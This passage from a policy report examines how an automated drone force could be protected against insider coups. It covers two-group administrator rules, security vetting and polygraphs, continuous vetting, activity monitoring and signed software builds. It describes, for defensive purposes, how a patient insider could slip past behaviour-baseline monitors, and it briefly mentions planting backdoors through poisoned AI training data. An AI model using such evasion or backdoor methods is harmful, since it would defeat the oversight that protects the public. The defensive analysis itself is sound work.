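In the bottom row, the second group adds no protection, so the force is no safer than one with five administrators who can each act alone. A real force's place in the table depends on who hires the two groups. If the groups share a manager or a contractor, or their members studied together at university, the force is probably near the bottom. A government could copy the Arab rulers who kept rival forces outside the defence ministry's chain of command, and have the ministry employ one group and the courts or a parliamentary office employ the other.

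Time-limited access reduces the risk further. If only one administrator from each group is on duty at a time, and the others have no access rights until their shift, then a plot needs both people on duty to be disloyal. The chance of that on any given shift is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. But if each group does contain a plotter, a random roster would put the two on duty together in one shift out of 25, or about once every eight days with three shifts a day, and they could wait for it. The roster protects the force only if it comes out too late for anyone to plan around it, or if the plotters need to act on a particular day.

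Carelessness can greatly increase the risk. Suppose that loyal administrators in the two groups approve one request in five without reading it. A single disloyal administrator then has a 20% chance of getting an approval from a loyal colleague, and the overall risk rises from 0.24% to about 2.1%. The unlocked server racks at the NSA were this kind of failure, since the agency had the rule but staff had stopped following part of it. Testers could send the administrators an occasional bogus request and count how many approve it.

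The same rule makes it harder for an administrator to ground the fleet to stop a coup. If each of the ten had a 20% chance of being willing to ground it when a president sent the drones against parliament, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was willing. The chance falls to 45% when both groups must agree. A parliament that mainly fears its president should not accept this, though a government that mainly fears its engineers would. One compromise is to let a single administrator ground a limited number of drones for an hour, and to require both groups for anything larger or for any change in who commands them.

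### Moving power to the people who write the automation

Under Alexander's plan, a script that does the work of nine administrators needs the rights of all nine, and whoever can change the script can use those rights. Dividing powers alone does not fix this side effect. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the NSA was moving to a cloud system that would rely on "machines, not manpower" to move and store sensitive data. Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* noted at the time that some experts doubted that automation was the answer.

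In the imaginary force, suppose the government keeps one administrator and automates the rest of the job. If any of the 40 engineers who write code can alter the automation, 41 people could each misuse it alone, and the chance that at least one is disloyal is 34%, more than three times the risk with ten administrators. If only four of the 40 can alter it, five people could misuse it alone and the chance is 4.9%, about half the original risk. Cutting administrators reduces the risk only if the force restricts who can write the automation as tightly as it once restricted who could be an administrator.

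Automation also removes the colleagues who could undo a strange change. A lone administrator who did not write the scripts may not understand them well enough to notice one.

Still, there is a good argument for Alexander's approach. Commands typed by an administrator take effect at once, and another person can usually see them only afterwards, whereas someone else can read a script and reject it before it runs. Automation is therefore safer than typing commands by hand if the force requires a second person to review every change, but more dangerous if programmers can change their own scripts.

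## Checking engineers before they are given access

Vetting is meant to keep disloyal engineers out of the job, while dividing powers limits the damage that any one of them can do. Cutting each engineer's risk of disloyalty by 90% would make the imaginary force much safer, but no government has shown that its background checks reduce the risk that much, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do so for coups.

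A security clearance is an official decision, after a background investigation, that a person may have access to secret information or systems. In October 2022 about 5.4 million people were eligible for access to US secrets or for posts that the government calls sensitive, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

### How an American engineer gets a Top Secret clearance

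An engineer hired by a contractor to run the force's update server may need a Top Secret clearance, but she cannot apply for one herself. Her employer's facility security officer starts the investigation once she has to work on a classified contract, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs (2017). The company therefore chooses who enters the process, and a company head who wanted an accomplice could put one forward.

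She then fills in a long questionnaire, which most applicants know as the SF-86. It covers roughly ten years of addresses and jobs, along with foreign relatives, travel, debts, arrests and drug use. One question is whether she has ever belonged to an organisation dedicated to overthrowing the US government by force. A false answer is a crime, but that is unlikely to deter someone planning a coup. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), contractors' staff must submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

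The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out most federal background checks. Its investigators compare an engineer's answers with police, court, credit, school and employment records. They interview her, and then people who know her, such as former managers and neighbours.

An official called an adjudicator reads the engineer's file and decides whether to grant access. The adjudicator follows the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent for the whole executive branch. The guidelines require the adjudicator to weigh the whole person, including how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether the engineer reported it herself. A debt that she is paying off may not matter much, but lying about it usually would. An adjudicator who still has doubts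 refuses access.

A Top Secret clearance takes more than 200 days, so the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can grant an engineer interim access. It does so after reading her questionnaire and running basic record checks, before anyone has talked to her old managers.

If DCSA refuses an engineer clearance, she gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) governs these reviews for contractors' staff. The hearing exists largely because of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who lost his job in the 1950s after the Navy withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist associations. The government never let him question his accusers, and in 1959 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. An engineer who is refused only interim access has no right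 to a hearing and must wait for the final decision.

Other agencies can accept her clearance without repeating the work, which saves months but also passes on any mistake.

Britain's highest regular clearance level, Developed Vetting, uses much the same evidence. UK Security Vetting's *DV guidance pack for applicants* lists checks of departmental, criminal, credit and Security Service records, along with questionnaires on security, finances and internet use and an interview with a vetting officer. *How invasive is Developed Vetting?*, a guide from the job board Security Cleared Jobs, says the interview typically lasts about three hours and can cover political views. Existing staff and contractors who lose a clearance can appeal to an independent panel, but people applying for a first job from outside government cannot.

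### What the guidelines test

The American guidelines have 13 headings, which fall roughly into five groups:

| Concern | Guidelines | What might count against an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and temptation | Foreign influence, financial considerations, sexual behaviour | Relatives in a hostile country, debts she cannot pay, an affair that a blackmailer could use |
| Judgement and self-control | Alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct | Heavy drinking at work, a recent arrest |
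| Honesty and respect for rules | Personal conduct, handling protected information, use of information technology | Lying on the questionnaire, entering a former employer's systems without permission |
| Competing commitments | Foreign preference, outside activities | Hiding a foreign passport, working for a foreign government |
| Loyalty | Allegiance to the United States | Supporting people who want to overthrow the government |

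Twelve of the 13 checks are about whether somebody could bribe, blackmail or mislead the engineer, whether she is careless or dishonest, or whether she favours another country. These are reasonable things to check, because plotters can more easily recruit an engineer who has gambling debts.

The guidelines also cover jobs that involve no secrets, if the holder could seriously harm national security. A technician who repairs police drones may never see a classified document, but a government could still call the job sensitive and vet whoever holds it. To do so, it would have to judge how sensitive a job is by what the holder can do to the machines.

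### Why vetting misses a coup led from above

The allegiance guideline formally covers coups. Adjudicators can refuse anyone who sympathises with people trying to overthrow the government by force or by "any other illegal or unconstitutional means". British policy also bars from sensitive work anyone who has taken part in attempts to undermine parliamentary democracy.

Officials have little evidence for judging an engineer's allegiance. "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators," the Security Executive Agent wrote. An engineer who joined an armed militia leaves such indicators, but one who will obey a general five years from now does not. According to ClearanceJobs (2015), officials rarely refuse or revoke a clearance on allegiance grounds. Henderson (2019), who writes about clearance rules, says most of what people would call disloyalty comes under the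 guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference. Officials therefore look mainly for agents of other countries.

In a self-coup, the engineer's orders come from her own minister or manager, perhaps with a legal opinion attached, so she may think she is being loyal by obeying. Vetting favours people who are solvent, discreet and obedient to rules, and a plotter in high office would want the same people. An applicant with a history of defying managers over orders she thought unlawful could look worse to an adjudicator, because "unwillingness to comply with rules and regulations" counts against her.

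The directive does not cover the president or the vice-president, so vetting guards against the people under a leader but not against a leader who attempts a self-coup. The directive also leaves out the president's and vice-president's staff, unless either of them orders otherwise for his or her own employees. There is a sensible reason to exempt the president, since voters choose the president and an agency that could veto their choice would itself be dangerous.

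An interviewer would learn little by asking the engineer what she would do if a president sent the drones against parliament, because every applicant would know the right answer. How she behaved when an earlier employer asked her to do something improper might be a better sign, though most people have never faced anything comparable to a coup.

### What the evidence on accuracy shows

Nobody knows how often background checks let a dangerous person through, because most disloyal people never act or are never caught, and a government cannot learn what the people it rejected would have done. The only part of vetting with a large body of research is the polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. An ordinary Top Secret clearance does not require one, but the CIA and the NSA use it on their staff.

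The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is still the main review. It found that examiners can use polygraph tests about a specific incident, such as a theft, to tell lies from truth well above chance, at least among people who have not learned to beat the tests. Screening employees is harder because the examiner does not know what the person might be hiding, so the questions are vague, and because almost none of the people tested are spies.

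The committee's chair, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, explained the result with an example. As Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, put it, suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, of whom ten are spies:

| Setting of the test | Spies caught | Spies who pass | People who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | About 1,600, nearly all innocent |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | About 40, nearly all innocent |

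At the strict setting, investigators would have to find the eight spies among 1,600 people, and the polygraph could not help them any further.

With the same error rates, the tests would give different results in the imaginary force, because its 1% risk of disloyalty is ten times the share of spies in Fienberg's example. If the force dismissed everyone who failed, the strict test would remove about 30 of its 198 or so loyal engineers and lower the chance that at least one disloyal engineer remained from 87% to 33%. The lenient test would remove about one loyal engineer and lower that chance only to 80%.

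These figures assume that the disloyal engineer has already done something and is lying about it. If so, a frightened government might think it worth losing a sixth of the staff to cut the risk by more than half. But the test would probably do little better than chance on an engineer who has not yet met the plotters, because she has nothing to hide. The committee found no plausible theory linking past conduct, such as drug use, to later conduct of a different kind, such as leaking secrets. It also doubted that the test would work against a serious spy who had trained to beat it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while selling secrets to Moscow.

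The polygraph can still be useful because people who believe in it confess. The committee found no evidence that a real polygraph gets more confessions than a fake one that the person believes is real. It was more concerned that officials who believe in the test would relax other precautions when somebody passes.

Little has changed since the review. Congress ordered the Energy Department to revise its polygraph programme in light of it, but in 2009 the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* still listed options ranging from expansion to abolition. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar examined the newer research and concluded that the committee's main findings still stood.

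The other evidence comes from people who passed vetting and then did harm. Snowden is the best known, but Jack Teixeira is closer to the engineers of an automated force. He was an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who kept an intelligence unit's network running. He held a Top Secret clearance and could read far more than his work required. From 2022 he posted secret documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, in Discord chat groups. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

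Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician, leaked classified documents to impress online friends, according to a list of insider cases from DVIDS (2025), the US military's media service. None of the 13 US security clearance guidelines deals with showing off, but he received his clearance despite other warning signs. His school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate reported remarks about guns and petrol bombs, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit. Supervisors later caught him looking at intelligence he had no reason to see, and Air Force investigators found that some supervisors had not reported all they knew.

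DVIDS also lists a 2025 case in which an IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency allegedly offered secrets in exchange for foreign citizenship. He worked in the division that looks for insider threats. According to prosecutors, he objected to the administration that took office that year. He had joined the agency in 2019, so investigators could not have discovered this objection at that time.

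A few bad cases among millions of cleared people show that vetting can miss technical staff with wide access. They do not show that vetting fails often, but a force with ten administrators cannot tolerate many misses.

### How strict to be

Deep checks on everyone are slow, and checks on only a few people may miss somebody who matters. Britain's Ministry of Defence Police, who guard nuclear sites, use two levels. According to their *UK Security Vetting*, every new entrant needs at least a Security Check, which covers credit, criminal and security records. Officers posted to the Atomic Weapons Establishment also need Developed Vetting, which includes interviews with the applicant and people who know them. The imaginary force could similarly give all 200 engineers the basic check and add the full one for the 25 who could do something dangerous alone. That only works if its inventory of dangerous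 powers is right. When an engineer moves into one of those 25 positions, the force should complete the deeper check before granting the new rights.

Citizenship rules are easier to apply. The United States normally gives clearances only to citizens, though a second nationality does not by itself disqualify anyone. Many Developed Vetting posts are open only to British nationals, according to the careers site Careers in Defence. Such rules make sense as a defence against foreign spies, but they do very little to prevent a coup, since nearly all the plotters will be citizens. They also shrink the pool of people with the right skills.

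Polygraphs for engineers would be hard to justify on this evidence, except perhaps as a way of getting confessions. The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening can drive away people with scarce skills, and good software engineers have other offers. A force that uses polygraphs anyway should follow the American rule that officials cannot refuse a clearance on the machine's readings alone. That rule gives less protection than it seems to, because an applicant who refuses an authorised test will normally not get the clearance.

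In a small force, the most important choice is what access to give engineers before their clearance is complete. Suppose 30 of the 200 engineers leave each year and each replacement waits 200 days for a full clearance. At any time, about 16 people would be working without a finished investigation. They could write code for a simulator or repair drones that are out of service, as long as they get no rights on the update server. A manager who is short of administrators will be tempted to grant them those rights.

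### Using AI in background checks

In a June 2026 talk, Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at DCSA, said that AI could cut parts of the clearance process from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The software would make "little tiny decisions" and give the results, with the evidence, to a person for approval. He did not name the systems. In a plan published the same month, DCSA (2026) promised that "people will own every trust decision." The agency aims to have at least ten AI projects in regular use by early 2027 and wants virtual interviews to become the default.

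Software could help by matching names against court records faster than a clerk can, and investigators with less paperwork could spend more time talking to people. But a reviewer who sees a neat file with a recommendation may approve it without reading the evidence. A DCSA official quoted in Air University's *Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role in National Security* put the agency's workload at about 10,000 investigations a day. If the software wrongly dismissed a warning in one case in a thousand, that would be ten cases a day, and reviewers might never see those warnings.

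Anthony Kuhn, a lawyer who represents clearance applicants, thinks AI will flag past marijuana use without accounting for circumstances that would excuse it, and so put more applicants at risk of refusal. He also said, in National Defense Magazine's *Law Firm Skeptical AI Can Help Speed Up Security Clearances*, that software cannot follow up with a former employer. Kuhn's firm earns money from disputed clearances, but he was arguing against a change that he expected to bring it more of that work.

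AI will not fill the guidelines' gap on coups. Before DCSA took its present name in 2019, Nehmer suggested that AI could help prevent a "Snowden-like event" by finding anomalies in bank, police and social media records, according to ExecutiveGov's *Mark Nehmer*. Such records show debts and arrests, which the guidelines already cover, but not whether an engineer would obey an unlawful order.

The Pentagon has also worked on AI to detect lies. Slides described in Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) show research since 2019 on "deceptive speech" and on reading emotions, with one early model trained partly on Twitter and Reddit posts. Scientists told reporters that such methods pick out lies about half the time, no better than guessing. DCSA then said that its current polygraph project includes no large language models, facial analysis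 or voice analysis, but did not address other software that looks for deception in language. Even a detector that was right 75% of the time would wrongly flag about 50 of the imaginary force's loyal engineers and miss one disloyal engineer in four.

A vetting system also creates new targets for attackers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background files of more than 20 million people, including details of debts, relatives and past drug use that could help someone choose whom to blackmail and how. Anyone who can change the software that sorts applicants can let a plotter in or keep an honest engineer out. The software's administrators therefore belong on the inventory of people with dangerous powers, even if they never work on the drones themselves.

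### Signs that vetting is failing

The plainest sign of poor vetting is that investigators close files without finishing them. In 2014 the US Justice Department accused USIS, then the largest private company doing federal background checks, of submitting at least 665,000 unfinished investigations to the government as complete. The alleged total was about 40% of the company's work over four and a half years. USIS had also done Edward Snowden's last reinvestigation. Speed targets encourage this practice, so overseers should worry when an agency reports only how fast it works.

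The US government also lacks reliable data on its security clearance process. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018, partly because nobody had measures of the quality of investigations. In 2025, GAO reviewed data from seven agencies and found that more than 60% were unreliable. It found that 86% of the figures on processing time were wrong, and that much of what Congress had received for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was.

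Delays in clearance decisions increase the number of people on interim access. At a March 2026 meeting recorded by NISPPAC (2026), a US advisory committee on industrial security, a contractors' representative complained that decisions were taking longer and asked DCSA to explain why. In a small force, the security office can count the engineers who have dangerous rights but no final clearance, and there should be none.

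Patterns in vetting decisions can reveal other faults. If human reviewers accept every recommendation the software makes, they have probably stopped reading the files. If managers keep asking for exceptions for the same team, or most new engineers come from one town, party or former employer, somebody may be favoring friends.

A security office can also test its vetting by including invented applicants with planted problems, such as a hidden debt, a false reference or a past dismissal for misusing administrator rights. Investigators who do not know which files are invented will miss some of the problems, and the share they miss is the closest vetting can come to an error rate.

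## Monitoring engineers after they are cleared

A clearance reflects what officials knew about an engineer on the day they granted it. She may later fall into debt or come to hate the government she works for. To catch such changes, the United States used to reinvestigate cleared people on a fixed schedule. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article by Jones on a job site for cleared workers, reports that a 2017 guide set the interval at six years for Top Secret clearances and ten for Secret.

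Continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks that run all the time, has now almost entirely replaced those reinvestigations. It mostly covers an engineer's life outside work. Agencies use separate software to record what she does on her work computer.

### From a record to a decision

If police arrested one of the imaginary force's maintainers for drunk driving, the FBI would tell the government in real time through a service called Rap Back. After a pilot, DCSA began extending the service to the wider contractor workforce in February (DCSA 2026). Other checks cover credit files, court records, reports of suspicious bank transactions and terrorism databases.

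When a match raises an alert, DCSA staff confirm that the record concerns the maintainer and not someone with the same name, and judge whether it is serious enough to matter under the clearance guidelines. If it is, an investigator may interview her and her managers, and an adjudicator decides whether she keeps her clearance, loses access while the investigation continues, or loses the clearance altogether. Jones stresses that an alert is not a finding against anyone. The maintainer must still report such events herself, and an arrest looks worse if she hid it.

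The body that oversees this reform publishes figures every quarter. These come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 and from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*:

| Measure | Earlier figure | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all vetted workers in continuous vetting | 72% (July to September 2025) | 78% |
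| Share of non-sensitive "public trust" workers, who could damage trust in the government but not national security | 27% (July to September 2025) | 54% |
| Reinvestigations scheduled in the quarter | 7,716 (January to March 2025) | 73 |
| Alerts waiting for a follow-up investigation | 9,000 (earlier in the quarter) | 27,000 |

DCSA stopped offering scheduled reinvestigations at the end of June, with a few exceptions. GAO's *Federal Workforce* reports that all national security staff were in continuous vetting by early 2025, so the gaps in coverage are in non-sensitive posts. Engineers who maintain a federal police fleet might hold such posts. The checks still run on older computer systems because the Pentagon has not finished a replacement it expected in 2019.

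DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier than periodic reinvestigation in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. The three-year figure is believable, since an arrest at a random point in a six-year cycle would go unnoticed for three years on average. The same reasoning gives five years for a ten-year cycle, so the seven-year figure seems high unless many reinvestigations were late.

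### How often an alert points to a saboteur

In its edition for the second half of 2025, the Performance Accountability Council put the rate at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people per quarter. An actionable alert contains something that nobody had reported. The rate fits Jones's estimate of roughly 50,000 actionable alerts in the last quarter of 2025, made by measuring the bars on an unlabelled chart. The system then covered four to five million people, which gives 1.0 to 1.25 alerts per 100.

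But the number had peaked near 125,000 one quarter earlier on the same chart, and the council has not explained the drop. The average also includes public trust workers, for whom the system checks fewer records, so the rate among engineers with Top Secret clearances could be higher.

At 1.13 per 100, the imaginary force's 200 engineers would produce about nine alerts a year, or 20 to 25 at the peak rate.

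Suppose that one engineer turns saboteur in every 2,000 years of staff time, or one every ten years in this force, and that the saboteur always triggers an alert. The 1% risk of disloyalty used earlier counted everyone willing to misuse the machines for plotters, and far fewer would ever try. In ten years the security office would receive about 90 alerts, one of which would concern the saboteur.

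An alert is still useful even though only about one in 90 flagged engineers is a saboteur. In any given year, a randomly chosen engineer has a one in 2,000 chance of being a saboteur, so an alert makes her about 22 times as likely to be one. But if the force dismissed everyone who triggered an alert, it would lose about 89 innocent engineers for each saboteur it removed.

The assumption that a saboteur always triggers an alert is optimistic, because a saboteur may have no debts or arrests. If record checks flagged only one saboteur in five, about one alert in 450 would be real.

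A small force has an advantage over a government that vets millions, because a single investigator could look into each alert properly if there were only nine a year, or about one every six weeks. During an investigation, the engineer could do work that needs no dangerous rights. If every case took two months, one or two engineers would be on such work at any time. The 25 people who could do something dangerous alone would account for about one alert a year.

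### Watching what engineers do on their computers

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) covers what US agencies call user activity monitoring. The monitoring software must be able to record keystrokes, capture the full content of emails and chats, take screenshots, keep copies of files and raise an alert when a user does anything on a chosen list. Agencies must run it on classified systems and on unclassified ones that hold information about weapons or military operations. The rule would therefore apply to a military drone fleet's software but probably not to a police fleet's.

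Many security teams also use software that models each administrator's normal behaviour. For several weeks it records when he logs in, which machines he uses and how many files he opens, and works out a usual range. An administrator who normally opens 30 to 50 configuration files a day stands out if he opens 120. The software also compares him with his colleagues, so that a busy release week doesn't make the whole team look suspicious.

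A patient plotter can evade a model that flags departures from an engineer's usual activity. If the model keeps updating and he increases the number of files he opens each day by two every week, he can go from 40 to 120 a day in 40 weeks without a single unusual week. An administrator who was already copying files when monitoring began will also look normal. Nor will the model detect an unlawful order to the drones if an engineer sends it with the same command he uses every day.

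Fixed triggers are therefore better for acts listed in the inventory of dangerous powers. Any change to the list of commanders, any gap in the logs and any use of the emergency account should raise an alert, whoever is responsible and however normal it looks. These events should be rare, so there will be few false alarms.

Behaviour models produce many more false alarms than record checks, because they judge every engineer every day. The force's 200 engineers work about 50,000 days a year between them:

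| Source of alerts | Alerts a year | Alerts for each real saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Record checks | 9 | 90 |
| Behaviour model that wrongly flags one working day in 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Behaviour model that wrongly flags one working day in 100 | 500 | 5,000 |

Combining the sources greatly reduces false alarms. If false alarms from the two systems are unrelated, and the behaviour model has the lower error rate, only about two innocent engineers in ten years will trigger both in the same month. If the saboteur also triggers both, about one in three of these cases is real. In practice some false alarms would be related, because an engineer going through a divorce may fall into debt and start working odd hours.

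### Insiders whom monitoring caught or missed

Nathan Laatsch knew how monitoring worked because he was employed in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat office. He was a data scientist and information security specialist, according to Good Morning America's *Intelligence agency IT specialist charged with attempting to provide classified information*. He was arrested in 2025 and pleaded guilty in August 2026. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* traces the investigation to an email in which he offered secrets to a friendly foreign government. An FBI agent posed as a foreign official and arranged for him to deliver the secrets.

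Prosecutors said a Defense Intelligence Agency IT specialist spent several weeks transcribing secret material at his desk and then handed over a thumb drive (SC Media, *DIA IT specialist charged in espionage attempt*). Software that looks for large downloads would probably miss someone copying documents by hand. The Justice Department said a tip started the case (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*).

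Monitoring works better after a leak than before one. In 2017 the NSA learned that a news outlet had one of its secret reports on Russian election hacking. The agency's logs showed that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. The FBI arrested her within days, but it did not arrest the CIA analyst Asif Rahman until November 2024, too late to contain his leak. The documents he leaked were on social media in October, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*.

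The FBI agent Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's case system for his own name to find out whether he was under suspicion. The system recorded his searches, but for years nobody looked at them.

These cases probably make monitoring look worse than it is, because agencies rarely publicise the people they stop early. They still suggest that logs are much more useful for finding out which of six people did something than for predicting which of 200 people will. Arresting someone quickly after a coup by an automated force does little good, so monitoring has to catch the preparations, such as an administrator testing a new permission.

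### The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program

Since the early 1960s, the US armed forces' Personnel Reliability Program has relied on supervisors to judge the people who handle nuclear weapons. A commander certifies each person after reviewing their record and medical history. From then on, the person and their supervisors, doctors and colleagues must report anything that might affect the person's reliability, such as a new medicine, a drinking problem or a crisis at home.

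The commander can take someone off nuclear duty the same day, without accusing them of anything, and put them back when the problem has passed. An airman on strong painkillers, for example, is temporarily unfit but expected to return. More serious problems lead to permanent removal.

In the mid-1970s the programme covered about 120,000 people and permanently removed about 5,000 of them a year, or roughly 4%, with drug use a leading reason. By 1990 the rate was closer to 3%. At the 1970s rate, the imaginary force would lose eight engineers a year, including one of the 25 with dangerous powers. Continuous vetting would flag slightly more people than that, but most of them would keep their jobs.

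Hardly any of the removed airmen can have been saboteurs. The argument for the programme is that a drunk or exhausted person can also cause a disaster, which is equally true of an administrator with access to 2,000 drones. Nuclear weapons are also protected by locks and two-person rules, so nobody has shown how much the programme itself adds to safety.

The programme depends on people reporting their friends. In 2014 the Air Force announced that dozens of nuclear launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating without reporting it. More than 90 officers eventually came under suspicion, all of them in posts that required certification. Investigators found the cheating while looking into drug use.

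Shift leaders in a force of engineers could still judge each day whether an administrator is fit to hold rights, at least for the 25 people with dangerous powers. They could withdraw those rights for a day without starting an investigation. This would not stop a plot that includes the shift leader, and it works poorly if the leader only sees the administrator on a video call.

### Putting the signs together

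In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, updated its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, first issued in 2020. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material covers remote work, artificial intelligence, visitor screening and the risks of dismissing an employee. CISA recommends a group drawn from physical security, personnel, computing, legal and privacy staff, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Such a group can connect an engineer's odd login hours with a recently missed promotion.

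CISA advises employers who dismiss someone to coordinate with computing and security staff, cut off physical and remote access according to the risk, and recover equipment. When the force dismisses an administrator, it should take these steps before telling him, because he could ground the fleet within hours.

The trade press disagrees about the insider threat guide's section on AI. According to Security Today, it warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters, which is how a dishonest engineer might plant a backdoor in a drone. Infosecurity Magazine found only material on AI that deceives employees, and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* also calls the AI content narrow. By either account, the guide is mainly about people.

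Security Today cites research, also cited by CISA, that puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. Most of those incidents involve careless or thieving employees rather than plotters, but a coup would be over long before then, so relying on detection is risky. However, according to CISA's earlier guidance, *Detecting and Identifying Insider Threats*, malicious acts are rarely spontaneous, so there is usually time for somebody to notice beforehand.

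Contractors must run their own monitoring programmes. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) requires a written plan, a named senior official employed by the company, and yearly training for cleared staff. This is a sensible safeguard against a disgruntled technician, but a weak one against a company head who is part of a plot, because the official works for him.

### What monitoring does to trust

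Colleagues often notice trouble before any software does, as Jack Teixeira's supervisors did, but they do not always report it. Monitoring depends on these reports but can also discourage them. Suppose colleagues would report 50% of saboteurs and software would independently catch 20%. Together they would catch 60%. If engineers resented the software and reported only 25% of saboteurs, the total would fall to 40%, less than the 50% that colleagues would report without the software.

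Engineers have reason to be wary of this monitoring. The personnel records the task force lists as useful include mental health and substance abuse records, outside jobs and equal opportunity complaints. An engineer who expects the insider threat office to read about her counselling may avoid counselling, and one who has complained of discrimination may wonder whether the complaint will count against her. The task force wants lawyers, privacy officials and whistleblower protection officials to help design each programme, and staff must sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring. Those protections make secret abuse harder, but an engineer who refuses to sign will probably have to find other work.

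A force can keep more of its engineers' trust by limiting its closest monitoring to the most sensitive systems. It could record every keystroke on the update server and the signing system, and keep only ordinary logs on the machines that technicians use for email. It could also promise that engineers who report their own debt or drinking will not lose their jobs for that alone, and publish how many people reported something and kept their jobs. If colleagues stop reporting concerns while the monitoring software keeps raising alerts, the force has probably lost its engineers' trust.

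The monitoring office also holds dangerous powers. Its staff can see everything an administrator types, which may include passwords, and they can learn from private messages who would refuse an unlawful order. That information would be very useful to a leader planning a self-coup. The inventory of dangerous powers should therefore include the office's staff, and an inspector outside the force should be able to see every search they make and ask for the reason.

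## Reviewing and signing changes to code and models

Monitoring is much less useful against an engineer who writes drone software than against an administrator who opens too many files, because the engineer can do harm during an ordinary day's work by writing a bad change that her colleagues accept. The main protection is a series of checks that her code must pass before it reaches the drone, each controlled by different people or computers.

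Suppose one of the 40 engineers who write code wants to change what a drone does when it loses contact with headquarters. It currently flies home and lands, and she wants it to circle for ten minutes first in case the connection comes back. The change is sensible, but plotters would also care about this part of the software, because commanders cannot recall a drone that has lost contact with them.

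### From the engineer's desk to the drone

She enters the change in a version control system, which stores every version of the software along with who changed what and when. At this point the change is only a proposal, and no drone runs it.

In code review, a colleague must read and approve an engineer's change. An industry standard called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well an organisation protects its software against tampering. At the highest level of SLSA's Source requirements, two trusted people must agree to every change. They must approve the final version, so an engineer who edits her change after the review needs approval again.

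The requirements let an organisation permanently exempt a trusted program, such as a bot that moves code from one place to another, from two-person review. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a companion document, is stricter and recommends that two people review even the changes that bots write. A force that lets AI write much of its code should follow the stricter advice.

An administrator of the version control system could switch off the review rule, make a change and switch the rule back on. Under SLSA, the organisation could then no longer claim to have enforced the rule continuously, and would have to start counting again from the next version. An inspector can therefore ask how long the rule has applied without a break.

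Next, a simulator cuts the drone's connection in a thousand different places and checks that the drone circles for ten minutes and then goes home. Tests like these find mistakes, but they rarely find an instruction that waits for a particular signal, because nobody thinks to send that signal.

A build server then turns the text that programmers write into the file that drones run. Whoever controls this server can add things that no reviewer has seen. That happened to the software company SolarWinds, where attackers broke into the build system and made it insert malicious code each time it ran. The standard defence is build provenance, a signed record of which source code and which steps produced a file. SLSA's *Build* describes three levels:

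| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the server built the file | Honest mistakes, since anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build server that creates and signs the record itself | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened server that keeps builds apart and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

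Reproducible builds provide a further check. Buildkite, a company that sells build software, defines reproducibility as the ability to produce identical files from the same source code and build environment. If the defence ministry and a parliamentary office each built the drone software on their own servers, the two files should match exactly, so a saboteur would need to control both servers to get round the check. Making builds match takes some work, because even a date stamp can make two untampered copies differ.

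The key holders then sign the finished file. In the imaginary force there are three of them, and if any one can sign alone, there is a 3% chance that at least one is disloyal. Several people can instead hold parts of the power to sign, so that a signature needs, for example, three out of five. The table assumes that each holder has a 1% chance of being disloyal and is out of reach 10% of the time:

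| Signatures needed | Chance that disloyal holders can sign | Chance that too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Requiring signatures from three of five key holders is safer and more reliable than requiring two of three, which justifies training two more holders. Holders cannot tell whether a finished file is safe by looking at it, so they will sign whatever arrives unless they first check the approvals and the build record. The drone must also reject unsigned files that a technician loads by cable, or the 150 maintainers can bypass every earlier check.

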